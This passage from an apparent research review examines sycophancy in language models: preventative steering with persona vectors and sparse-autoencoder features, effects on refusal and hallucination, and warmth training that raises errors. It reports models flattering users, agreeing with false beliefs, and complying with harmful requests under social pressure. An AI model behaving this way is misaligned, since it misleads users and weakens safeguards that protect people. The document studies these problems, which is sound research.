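A persona vector averages over whole replies, whereas a CAA vector comes from a single answer letter. The persona vector can therefore also capture tone, length and anything else that differs between the two groups of replies.

The sycophancy instructions include one to agree with users even when that makes the model's answers less accurate, and another to emphasize praise and make users feel validated. The resulting vector therefore mixes agreement, praise and validation, and any of these could cause a side effect of using it.

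### Why adding sycophancy during training leaves less of it

In fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of an example reply from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong these predictions are. If the example flatters the user more than the model predicted, training makes the model more flattering.

Adding a sycophancy vector *v* at strength α changes the loss at a rate of

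**d(loss)/dα = Σ gₜ · v**

where *gₜ* is the gradient at token *t*, meaning how the loss responds to small changes in the activations there. If the sum is negative, more sycophancy would improve the predictions, so training pushes the model toward it. If the sum is positive, the vector has already added more sycophancy than the examples call for, and training pushes back.

Suppose that one number represents the model's sycophancy, that it starts at 1, and that the training examples fit best at 5.

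| Vector (invented numbers) | Start of training | Change the weights learn | After removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Adds 3 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| Adds 6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |

The weaker vector leaves less sycophancy for the weights to learn during training. With the stronger one, the weights learn to counteract the vector, so the model ends up less sycophantic than before training.

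Real training doesn't compensate this exactly, but the pattern is similar. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on very sycophantic replies, which raised its sycophancy score from 1.6 to 94.1. When they added the vector during training, the score reached only 37.2 at a strength of 2 and 3.2 at a strength of 9.

Most tests of the mechanism used a vector for an "evil" persona. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but protection kept increasing up to a strength of 9. If the vector worked only by leaving the model less to learn, it would work best near 0.75, so much of the protection must come from overshooting and the pushback that follows.

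The push along the vector explains only part of the effect. Grant and colleagues also changed this push directly, without adding a vector. When they forced it to point away from the evil trait, the trait's score after training was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they deleted the push, the score was still 89.6, so the model can learn the trait in other ways. Sycophancy fits this explanation less well. In ordinary training, with no vector added, the initial push pointed very slightly away from sycophancy, yet the model became extremely sycophantic.

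### What else the model fails to learn

A vector strong enough to block sycophancy can also keep the model from learning harmless traits from the same data. Grant and colleagues rewrote the sycophantic training replies in capital letters. About 99% of the letters in the model's own replies were capitals after ordinary training, compared with 36% after training with the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2.

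Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Inoculation Adapters*, which compared preventative steering with several other training methods. In each of their nine setups, the training examples combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often taught less of the wanted one, although the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between setups.

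In September 2025, two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors published follow-up experiments on Qwen2.5-7B from the Anthropic Fellows Program. To measure this side effect for new facts, they trained the model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, writing each fact as 20 different question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy on new questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more.

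The researchers suspect that the model does not distinguish new facts from invented ones, because both lie outside what it has learned. Training on new facts may therefore teach it to produce claims it is uncertain about. They added a hallucination vector during training, or subtracted it during generation, just strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level.

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
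|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Steering during generation | 37% |

Preventative steering lowered the score by 14 points, and steering during generation lowered it by 56. MMLU scores hardly changed with preventative steering, which is unsurprising because MMLU tests knowledge the model had before this training. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed that the model had learned fewer of the facts it was being taught.

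The other experiment comes closer to reducing the ordinary sycophancy of an existing model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless medical answers, some of which the model had written itself. The model was already somewhat sycophantic, and this data did not make it more so. Adding the vector during training reduced its sycophancy score to about zero. This is the result expected from the invented example when the data do not increase sycophancy and training has to counteract the vector. MMLU scores again changed very little.

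This was a promising result, but the follow-up did not measure refusal, warmth or updating on evidence.

### Refusal after training with the sycophancy vector

Tang and colleagues tested refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each model on sycophantic replies while adding the vector at strengths from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25. The copy trained at strength 0, without the vector, is the comparison.

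The safety tests were HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. On HarmBench, a classifier decides whether each reply carries out the harmful request, and the attack success rate is the share of replies that do. On XSTest, GPT-4 labels each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A higher result on any of the three means the model is less safe.

When trained without the vector, all three models had trait scores between 89% and 100%. The table shows their sycophancy at a steering strength of 3, and how two of the safety results changed between strengths of 0 and 3.

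| Model | Sycophancy at strength 3 | HarmBench attack success | Compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Tang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT scores fell from 17% to 5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 67% to 61% on Qwen2.5-14B. In every model, at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-14B would have seemed unaffected if tested only on HarmBench, but considerably less safe if tested only on XSTest.

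The tests may disagree partly because they score answers differently. Vague help adds little to a model's StrongREJECT score, so a model that agrees to more requests but gives less useful answers could look safer on StrongREJECT and less safe on XSTest. The tests also use different prompts, and a model can become stricter about one kind of request and laxer about another.

Most of the changes are too small to interpret. Tang and colleagues report a 46% relative increase in Llama's HarmBench result. All their HarmBench percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, which would mean Llama went from carrying out 13 harmful requests to 19. They trained one model at each steering strength and give no confidence intervals, so the six extra requests could easily be due to chance.

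Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured such chance differences by fine-tuning models three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The three versions differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. These figures are only a rough guide because the study used different data and training settings, but the HarmBench changes of 4 and 6 points are close to the median. The 17-point rise on XSTest is harder to attribute to chance, though it also needs to be replicated.

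These results count against a strong link between sycophancy and direct refusal, at least for sycophancy that a model has just learned from fine-tuning. If the same tendency to please users caused both sycophancy and harmful compliance, the models should have refused more as sycophancy fell, and the model with the largest fall should have changed most. Llama's sycophancy fell by at least 61 points, yet its refusals barely changed. Qwen2.5-14B's sycophancy fell by less than 24 points, and its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose.

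The weak suppression in the two Qwen models limits that conclusion. Both remained far more sycophantic than any of the original models, whose trait scores were at most 34%. Tang and colleagues note that they chose the steering layer for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up from the smaller model, and a better layer might have suppressed sycophancy more. On Qwen2.5-7B, Grant and colleagues reduced sycophancy to 37.2 at the same layer with a steering strength of only 2, so details of the training or scoring evidently also matter.

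### The hallucination vector had a much larger effect

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with hallucinated replies and a hallucination vector. The safety results changed far more than the trait did.

| Model | Hallucination at strength 3 | HarmBench attack success, no vector | HarmBench attack success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
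| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Attack success fell by 39 to 85 points, well beyond the differences Cao and colleagues saw between seeds. Most of the drop occurred by a strength of 1.25, when every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. A developer who looked only at hallucination would have thought the vector did almost nothing.

The effect varied by model and test. Llama's attack success rate fell to a minimum of 14.5% at a steering strength of 2.25, then rose again. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts leveled off at 25–30% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% for Qwen2.5-14B, while the rates on the other two tests approached zero.

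For every model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths tested, and the replies stayed coherent. Stable MMLU scores are not evidence of stable refusal, because MMLU contains no questions that a model should decline. A model can lose or regain most of its refusals without its score changing. Here the change in refusal made the models safer, but MMLU would be equally uninformative about a change that made them more dangerous.

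### The fine-tuning data may explain the difference

Without any vector, models trained on the hallucinated replies were much less safe than those trained on the sycophantic ones. HarmBench attack success was 61% versus 8% in Llama, 72% versus 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 91% versus 48% in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination data apparently destroyed much of the models' refusal behavior, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly counteracted this damage.

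Fine-tuning often weakens refusal even when the data are harmless. Of the 138 fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, 84 had a rate of compliance with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than that of the model they came from. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank, but gave a plan after brief training on ordinary instructions and answers. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

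The fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier for harmful requests from each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. On activations at the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. But just before the reply began, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones, and they had moved further in models that refused less. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and a vector could protect that link without teaching the model anything about harm.

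Hallucination data may be especially damaging because it teaches models to answer when they should decline. One of the instructions used for the hallucination vector is to make up a plausible answer instead of admitting uncertainty. The vector therefore probably points away from "I don't know", which may be close to pointing away from refusal in general.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this link. The researchers built separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including declining requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but steering toward any of them made models decline more harmful requests. The kinds of refusal were still not identical, because models declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests even after the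 researchers removed the direction for safety refusals.

If the hallucination vector partly suppresses refusal, adding it during training would put less pressure on the model to unlearn refusal. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to measure the angle between the hallucination vector and Joad and colleagues' vectors in the same model, then repeat the training with the overlapping part removed.

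The vector may also interfere with learning more generally. In Grant and colleagues' version of the capital-letters experiment for hallucination, a vector at a strength of 9 reduced the unrelated use of capitals more than it reduced hallucination. The share of capitals fell from 99% to 65%, while the hallucination score fell only from 99.8 to 96.0. If the model also learns from the data to comply with harmful requests, the vector might block that too, without any particular connection to refusal. Tang and colleagues had no random-direction control, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

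The audit also doesn't report the original models' scores on the safety tests, so it can't show whether steering only preserved the models' refusals or made them stricter than before. Llama was probably still less safe than before training. It complied with 22.0% of harmful requests on HarmBench after training with the hallucination vector, while Cao and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% on a similar test.

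The starting point also helps explain why the sycophancy vector did little in Llama, where attack success was only 8.2% without it. It doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5-14B, which carried out 48% of the HarmBench requests after training on sycophantic replies. The sycophancy vector did not change that rate, although there was plenty of room to lower it.

### Harmless requests and ordinary sycophancy

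Tang and colleagues left out XSTest's safe prompts, so they did not measure over-refusal. The two Qwen models that carried out about 5% of harmful requests after hallucination steering might have regained the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they might have started refusing many harmless requests as well. The second possibility is serious because every refusal vector Joad and colleagues tested also increased over-refusal, and refusal and over-refusal rose together as the steering became stronger. The same gap affects the sycophancy results, where a small improvement on HarmBench could have come with a loss of helpfulness.

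The audit doesn't establish that preventative steering is safer than steering during generation either. Tang and colleagues steered the original models during generation, which pushed the trait scores below 6%, but they measured only the trait and coherence in those models and did not run the three safety tests.

Finally, Tang and colleagues trained sycophancy into their models and tested how much of it the vector could prevent. Most developers want to reduce the milder sycophancy that a model already has. The medical experiment reduced existing sycophancy but didn't measure refusal. The audit measured refusal, but not after reducing existing sycophancy. Wang and colleagues measured refusal, including under social pressure, after preventative steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts.

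## Feature injection during training and refusal under pressure

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that is less eager to please also refuses more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers and used a form of preventative steering to limit how much sycophancy the models learned. Sycophancy was up to 53.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the models did not consistently refuse more harmful requests when these were stated plainly. When the same requests came with social pressure, refusal rose by 14.5 to 26.4 points. However, the pressure results come from different versions of the models, and the experiment lacks several controls needed to show whether lower sycophancy caused the gain.

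### Finding one feature for sycophancy

The study used Qwen3.5 base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. They have 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 35B), though the largest uses only about 3 billion per token.

Instead of averaging activations to get a steering vector, Wang and colleagues took one from a sparse autoencoder. In the 2B model, the activations at one layer are a list of 2,048 numbers per token, and a single number can help to represent many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

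**activations ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀**

Each *f* is a feature, meaning a fixed direction in the activations, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at this token. The dictionary for the 2B model has 32,768 features, but the autoencoder keeps only the 50 strongest for each token. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sums closely match the original activations.

Because so few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something recognizable. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on the autoencoders used in this study, describes a model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. A Chinese-language feature was highly active, and suppressing it stopped the switch.

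To find a feature for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues generated requests in seven areas: bad plans, emotional distress, false factual premises, faulty reasoning, questionable conduct, biased judgments and harmful requests. They took 200 requests from each area, 1,400 in all, and did the following with each model:

1. The model answered every request once under an instruction to be sycophantic and once under an instruction to be independent.
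2. The researchers scored every feature on each answer by averaging its five highest activations in the first 128 tokens.
3. They subtracted the independent answer's score from the sycophantic answer's score, averaged the differences over the 1,400 pairs, and chose the feature with the largest average.

Steering confirmed that the chosen feature affects behavior. In the 2B model, adding it turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.

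One pair in seven involves a harmful request, where the sycophantic answer complies and the independent answer keeps to safety limits by refusing. The feature should therefore be more likely to affect refusal than one found from flattery alone.

### Training with the feature added

The training data combined 1,000 sycophantic answers with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. During training, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activations at a fixed strength, then removed it before every test. As with persona vectors, adding the trait through the activations leaves less of it for training to build into the weights. A negative strength pushes the model away from sycophantic answers, so training has to build more of the trait into the weights.

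Wang and colleagues then tested the models on 400 new prompts from the same seven areas. They used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether each reply contained excessive flattery, approval-seeking or validation. The 35B model gave 345 sycophantic replies after ordinary fine-tuning and 131 after fine-tuning with the feature added at a strength of 5.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with three random features from the same dictionary. The table shows how many points higher the sycophancy rate was after negative injection than after positive injection, averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5.

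| Model | Chosen feature | Three random features |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.8 | −5.8, 0.5 and 1.2 |
| 9B | 6.5 | −1.1, 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 35B | 41.0 | −14.5, −6.0 and 15.0 |

At these low strengths, the chosen feature clearly reduced sycophancy more than the random ones did. At higher strengths in the 35B model, random features sometimes reduced it at least as much as the chosen feature, so part of the reduction there may come from disturbing the training in any direction.

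### Direct refusal does not follow sycophancy

Wang and colleagues sent the models their 296 SORRY-Bench requests directly, without added pressure. The 35B model, whose sycophancy had fallen by 53.5 points, refused 242 requests, up from 237, a rise of only 1.7 points. The 2B model, whose sycophancy had fallen by 43.0 points, refused 21 fewer requests, a drop of 7.1 points. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less often.

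After ordinary fine-tuning, the 2B model refused only 41.9% of the requests and the 35B model about 80%, so both had room to improve. If the same eagerness to please had caused both the sycophancy and much of the harmful compliance, reducing sycophancy this much should have raised refusal noticeably.

Random features increased direct refusal at least as much as the chosen feature did, although they had less effect on sycophancy at low strengths. Therefore, even the five extra refusals in the 35B model are weak evidence that reducing sycophancy helped.

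Injection with a negative strength raised sycophancy in all three models. Direct refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model. This is a weaker test, at least for the 35B model, because ordinary fine-tuning had already made 86% of its replies sycophantic, so the rate could rise by at most 14 percentage points.

Finding the feature with harmful requests should have favored a link with refusal, which makes these results more convincing. The sycophancy score also overlaps with refusal, since 57 of its 400 prompts are harmful requests. Even so, refusal did not consistently rise as sycophancy fell.

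Other training experiments suggest that the link is weak. Tang and colleagues found no consistent change in refusal in their persona-vector audit. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning fully trained OpenAI and Qwen assistants on sycophantic answers raised several measures of misalignment, including harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, by less than 5 points.

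Steering toward sycophancy during generation weakened refusal in experiments by Li and colleagues, but the cause may be the steering vector rather than sycophancy itself. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) removed the part of several steering vectors that weakened refusal and kept most of the intended effect.

### Refusal under pressure falls and then recovers

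Wang and colleagues repeated the test after adding social pressure and a demand for a direct answer to each request. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers lowered refusal by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. Selected versions trained with the feature refused more often than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points respectively.

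The share of the loss recovered is the gain from injection divided by the loss from ordinary fine-tuning. For the 35B model, it is 78 / 82, or 95%.

| Model | Refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning | Refusals regained with injection | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23 | 52 | 226% |
| 9B | 75 | 43 | 57% |
| 35B | 82 | 78 | 95% |

The 2B model's share exceeds 100% because it ended up refusing more pressured requests than it did before any fine-tuning. The percentage is so large partly because the model had lost few refusals.

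Wang and colleagues also reported direct refusal rates for these versions. Each cell below gives the rate for plain requests, then the rate for the same requests under pressure.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 41.9% → 65.2% | 41.9% → 57.4% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| 9B | 87.2% → 90.9% | 78.4% → 65.5% | 76.7% → 80.1% |
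| 35B | 88.9% → 91.9% | 80.4% → 64.2% | 85.8% → 90.5% |

Before fine-tuning, pressure made all three models refuse more, possibly because a demand not to refuse made the requests look more suspicious. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same text made the two larger models refuse less, and injection reversed that change. This pattern is better evidence of a specific effect on how the models respond to pressure than the recovery percentages are, because a general loss of refusal would have lowered the refusal rates with and without pressure but would not have made pressure reduce refusals.

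To isolate the effect of pressure, the researchers looked at requests that both fine-tuned versions of a model had refused when stated plainly. The 35B model had 235 of these. Under pressure, the ordinary version alone gave harmful help on 54 of them, and the injected version alone on none. The corresponding counts were 29 and 2 out of 221 for the 9B model, and 16 and 1 out of 119 for the 2B model. The choice of requests can't explain differences this lopsided. However, a model that had become more cautious in general could still produce them, because it might refuse each request by a wider margin.

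### How both results can be true

A plain harmful request gives the model little information about how to earn the user's approval. When the user adds that a refusal would disappoint them, the model can please them only by complying. Eagerness to please could therefore affect whether the model refuses under pressure but have almost no effect otherwise.

A simple rule illustrates this. Suppose a model refuses when

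**harm > threshold + eagerness × pressure**

*Harm* is how harmful the request appears, *eagerness* is how much weight the model gives to the user's approval, and *pressure* is how much the user makes approval depend on compliance. Suppose harm is 5 and the threshold is 3. With no pressure, the right-hand side is 3 regardless of eagerness, so the model refuses. With a pressure of 2, an eagerness of 2 raises the right-hand side to 7, so the model complies. Reducing eagerness to 0.5 lowers the right-hand side to 4, and the model refuses again.

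The 9B model fits this rule best. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, injection raised its refusal rate under pressure by 14.5 points and lowered its direct refusal rate by 1.7. The 35B model fits fairly well, with gains of 26.4 points under pressure and 5.4 without it. The 2B model doesn't fit. Its refusal rate rose by 17.6 points under pressure but by 33.8 without it, so something other than resistance to pressure must have changed.

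The rule also assumes that the model recognizes the harm and complies anyway. Wang and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis and did not measure it. The harm classifier that Cao and colleagues applied to fine-tuned models could test it. If the classifier still detected harm in pressured requests that the model fulfilled, failure to recognize harm would be a less likely explanation for the model's compliance.

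### The two tests used different versions

The main results for direct refusal and for refusal under pressure come from models trained with different injection strengths. The table compares direct refusal at both strengths with direct refusal after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Strength in the direct test | Change in direct refusal | Strength in the pressure test | Change in direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
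| 2B | 5 | −7.1 points | 10 | +33.8 points |
| 9B | 40 | Slight fall | 80 | −1.7 points |
| 35B | 5 | +1.7 points | 30 | +5.4 points |

One version of the 2B model became worse at refusing plain requests, and a different version became better at refusing pressured ones. The version that improved under pressure improved even more on plain requests. The contrast between the two kinds of refusal does appear within a single version of the 9B model and, less sharply, of the 35B model.

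Doubling the strength for the 2B model changed a loss of 21 direct refusals into a gain of 100. Wang and colleagues trained the models at many strengths, so it matters how they chose which ones to report. For the direct test, they chose versions by sycophancy and reply quality, without using the refusal results. For the pressure test, they list the positive strengths but give no similar rule, and they call the revised recipes exploratory. If they considered the pressure results when choosing, the recovery will look larger than it would in a new experiment.

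The 35B model's 95% recovery came at a strength of 30, outside the range of −30 to 15 in which the researchers had seen no obvious deterioration in its replies. Only 2.0% of this version's replies on the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear, so broken text probably doesn't explain the recovery. But at higher strengths in this model, random features could also match the sycophancy feature's effect on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues report no random-feature results under pressure, so the recovery might not depend on the sycophancy feature.

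Each version also comes from a single training run, and Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in the random seed can differ widely in harmful compliance. All three models showed gains, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, but the size of each gain remains uncertain.

### Other explanations for the loss and the recovery

Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and such data can weaken refusal even when it contains no flattery. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models on Alpaca three times each. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in all 21 cases, with a median rise of 22. In these cases they trained only a small set of added weights. In the two models where they compared this with training all the weights, as Wang and colleagues did, training all the weights weakened refusal further.

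The two studies used different models and training settings, so this doesn't show that Alpaca caused the losses in the Qwen3.5 models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered direct refusal rates by 8.8 points in the 9B model and 8.4 in the 35B model with no social pressure in the prompt, which suggests that more than eagerness to please was involved. A copy trained on the Alpaca examples alone would show how much of the loss came from the sycophantic answers, but the study does not include one.

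Better instruction-following could also explain part of the larger loss under pressure. A base model that has just learned to follow instructions may comply with the demand for a direct answer without becoming more approval-seeking. Testing the social appeal and the demand separately would distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers added the feature while the model learned from both kinds of examples, so the injection might have prevented some of the damage from Alpaca as well as some of the sycophancy. Grant and colleagues' capital-letters experiments showed that a strong vector can block the learning of unrelated traits.

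The harmful requests among the 1,400 pairs make the pressure result harder to interpret, although they strengthen the negative result for direct refusal. The feature may partly represent compliance with harmful requests. If so, adding it during training could protect refusal even if flattery and validation play no part. Repeating the search with only the other six areas would test this.

Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either, so the 2B model, which gave 100 more direct refusals, may simply refuse more requests of every kind. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that emotional wording makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests but has no consistent effect on refusals of harmful ones. A model that resists emotional pressure might therefore turn away a distressed user with a harmless question. Adding the same pressure to harmless requests would show whether it does.

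### Limiting new sycophancy is different from removing it

As in the persona-vector audit, the models were trained on sycophantic answers, and the intervention only limited what they learned. The results matter most to developers whose training data contain a lot of flattery. They suggest that such data can make a model easier to pressure into complying with harmful requests, and that injection can prevent much of this damage in some models.

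These results are much weaker evidence about a finished assistant that is already somewhat sycophantic. Reducing its sycophancy would mean changing behavior already in the weights, and the assistant would also have had refusal training, which these base models had not received as a separate stage. The gains in the two larger models are also relative to the damaged versions. After training with injection, the 9B model's refusal rate under pressure was still 10.8 points lower than before any fine-tuning, and the 35B model's was 1.4 points lower. Only the 2B model surpassed its starting rate under pressure, and its refusal rate on direct requests rose even further above its starting point.

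## Training models to be warmer or colder

The experiments so far changed sycophancy and looked for side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instead trained models to sound warmer, and found that the models made more mistakes and agreed with more false beliefs. That links warmth to sycophancy, but it doesn't show that removing sycophancy must also reduce warmth. In the few experiments that test this directly, models often did become colder, though most of the loss of warmth was avoidable.

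### Making five models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 1,617 conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations and compared each model with its original version.

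They checked warmth with a metric called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to estimate how much more likely a reply would be after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so they tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

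The human ratings matter because the SocioT Warmth metric is questionable. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. SocioT Warmth picked the more empathetic of two replies only 31% of the time, worse than chance, while GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time. Empathy and warmth are not identical, but a warmth score that often disagrees with people's empathy ratings needs a second check.

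The test questions all had known answers. They came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and a set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers also added remarks to the questions. In these remarks, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, said how much was at stake or stated a false belief.

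### More errors, especially with sad or mistaken users

Warm models made more errors on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models depended on what the user added.

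| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Any emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sycophancy accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap. In the analysis that produced the last two rows, the gap was 6.8 points even when the user added neither a belief nor an emotion. Those 6.8 points suggest a general loss of accuracy, since the user stated no belief for the model to agree with.

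Some of the other errors may come from a similar tendency, because the questions can suggest a false answer. In a plain-language summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) cites a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Sadness had a large effect, even though a sad remark doesn't suggest an answer for the model to agree with. The warm models may have learned to comfort users who seem vulnerable rather than correct them. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, so the models were not reacting to every social cue.

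The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives almost the same figures, though its rise on the disinformation questions is 5.2 points instead of 5.4. It also reports that sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it compares the 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8. The *Nature* version uses a baseline of 7.4 and reports an increase of 60%.

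### What the controls rule out

The researchers ran several checks to separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning itself. These included tests on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests).

| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | Similar scores, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU | The training damaged general ability |
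| AdvBench | Similar refusal rates | The training weakened safeguards in general |
| Adjusting for reply length | The gap shrank only from 7.4 to 7.0 points | Warm replies contained more errors because they were shorter |
| Training three models on cold replies | Between 13 points fewer errors and 3 points more | Any fine-tuning on these conversations causes the errors |
| Asking three models for warmth in a system prompt | More errors, but a smaller and less consistent effect | Only fine-tuning produces the trade-off |

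The AdvBench result also offers some evidence against the idea that one eagerness to please explains both flattery and harmful compliance. Sycophancy rose while direct refusal stayed about the same, which fits the weak link that Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found. The evidence is limited because the researchers had included refusals in the training data so that the models would not unlearn them, and because AdvBench doesn't add social pressure to its requests.

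Cold training is the most important control. GPT-4o rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. Models trained on these rewrites made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The preprint's figure is about 90%, but it covers two models instead of three.

Cold training also comes closest to testing what happens when warmth is removed. If the original models' warmth had caused many of their errors, colder models should have been clearly more accurate. Llama-70B improved, but Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, even though training them to be warmer had made them less accurate.

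The controls can't show which part of the warm style caused the errors. The researchers defined warmth to include "validating language" as well as empathy and informal language. A model trained on replies that validate users may learn to validate false claims, even if a friendly tone alone would have been harmless.

### A control with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on ShareGPT itself causes much of the loss in accuracy. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 9 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 3 in a DeepSeek-R1 model. Training on the warm rewrites lowered it by 9, 6 and 2 points, respectively, so warmth did not add to the loss.

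The warm rewrites didn't clearly increase sycophancy either. The share of non-sycophantic answers differed by less than 1 percentage point between the two versions of each model. This is a weak test, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer to more than 93% of the questions and had little room to become more so.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their neutral control was ChatGPT replies from 2023 or earlier. Irpan and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on an older model's answers can itself reduce ability. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o write both the warm and the cold replies. Their cold models show that the conversations alone don't explain the errors in their warm models. However, a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o would have been a better control for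 both studies.

### Why the reverse doesn't follow

In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user says they are feeling down and believe that the Earth is flat. The model can reply warmly or coldly, and it can agree with the claim or correct it.

| | Agrees | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry you're feeling low. And you're right, the Earth is flat." | "I'm so sorry you're feeling low. The Earth is round, though, and I'd be glad to go through how we know." |
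| Cold | "Yes, it is flat." | "No. The Earth is a sphere." |

Warmth training moved some replies from the bottom-right cell to the top-left cell. Training against sycophancy has to move replies from the left column to the right column, but they can end up in either row.

Sycophancy can have more than one cause, so reducing it doesn't have to involve reversing the effect of warmth. For example, a hypothetical model might agree with 10 out of 100 false claims, 4 because of its warm style and 6 because it treats users' opinions as instructions, as Wei and colleagues suspected Flan-PaLM did. Eliminating the second cause would reduce the total to 4 without changing the model's warmth. Reducing it further would require changing the warm style or what that style leads the model to do.

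### Reducing sycophancy and measuring empathy

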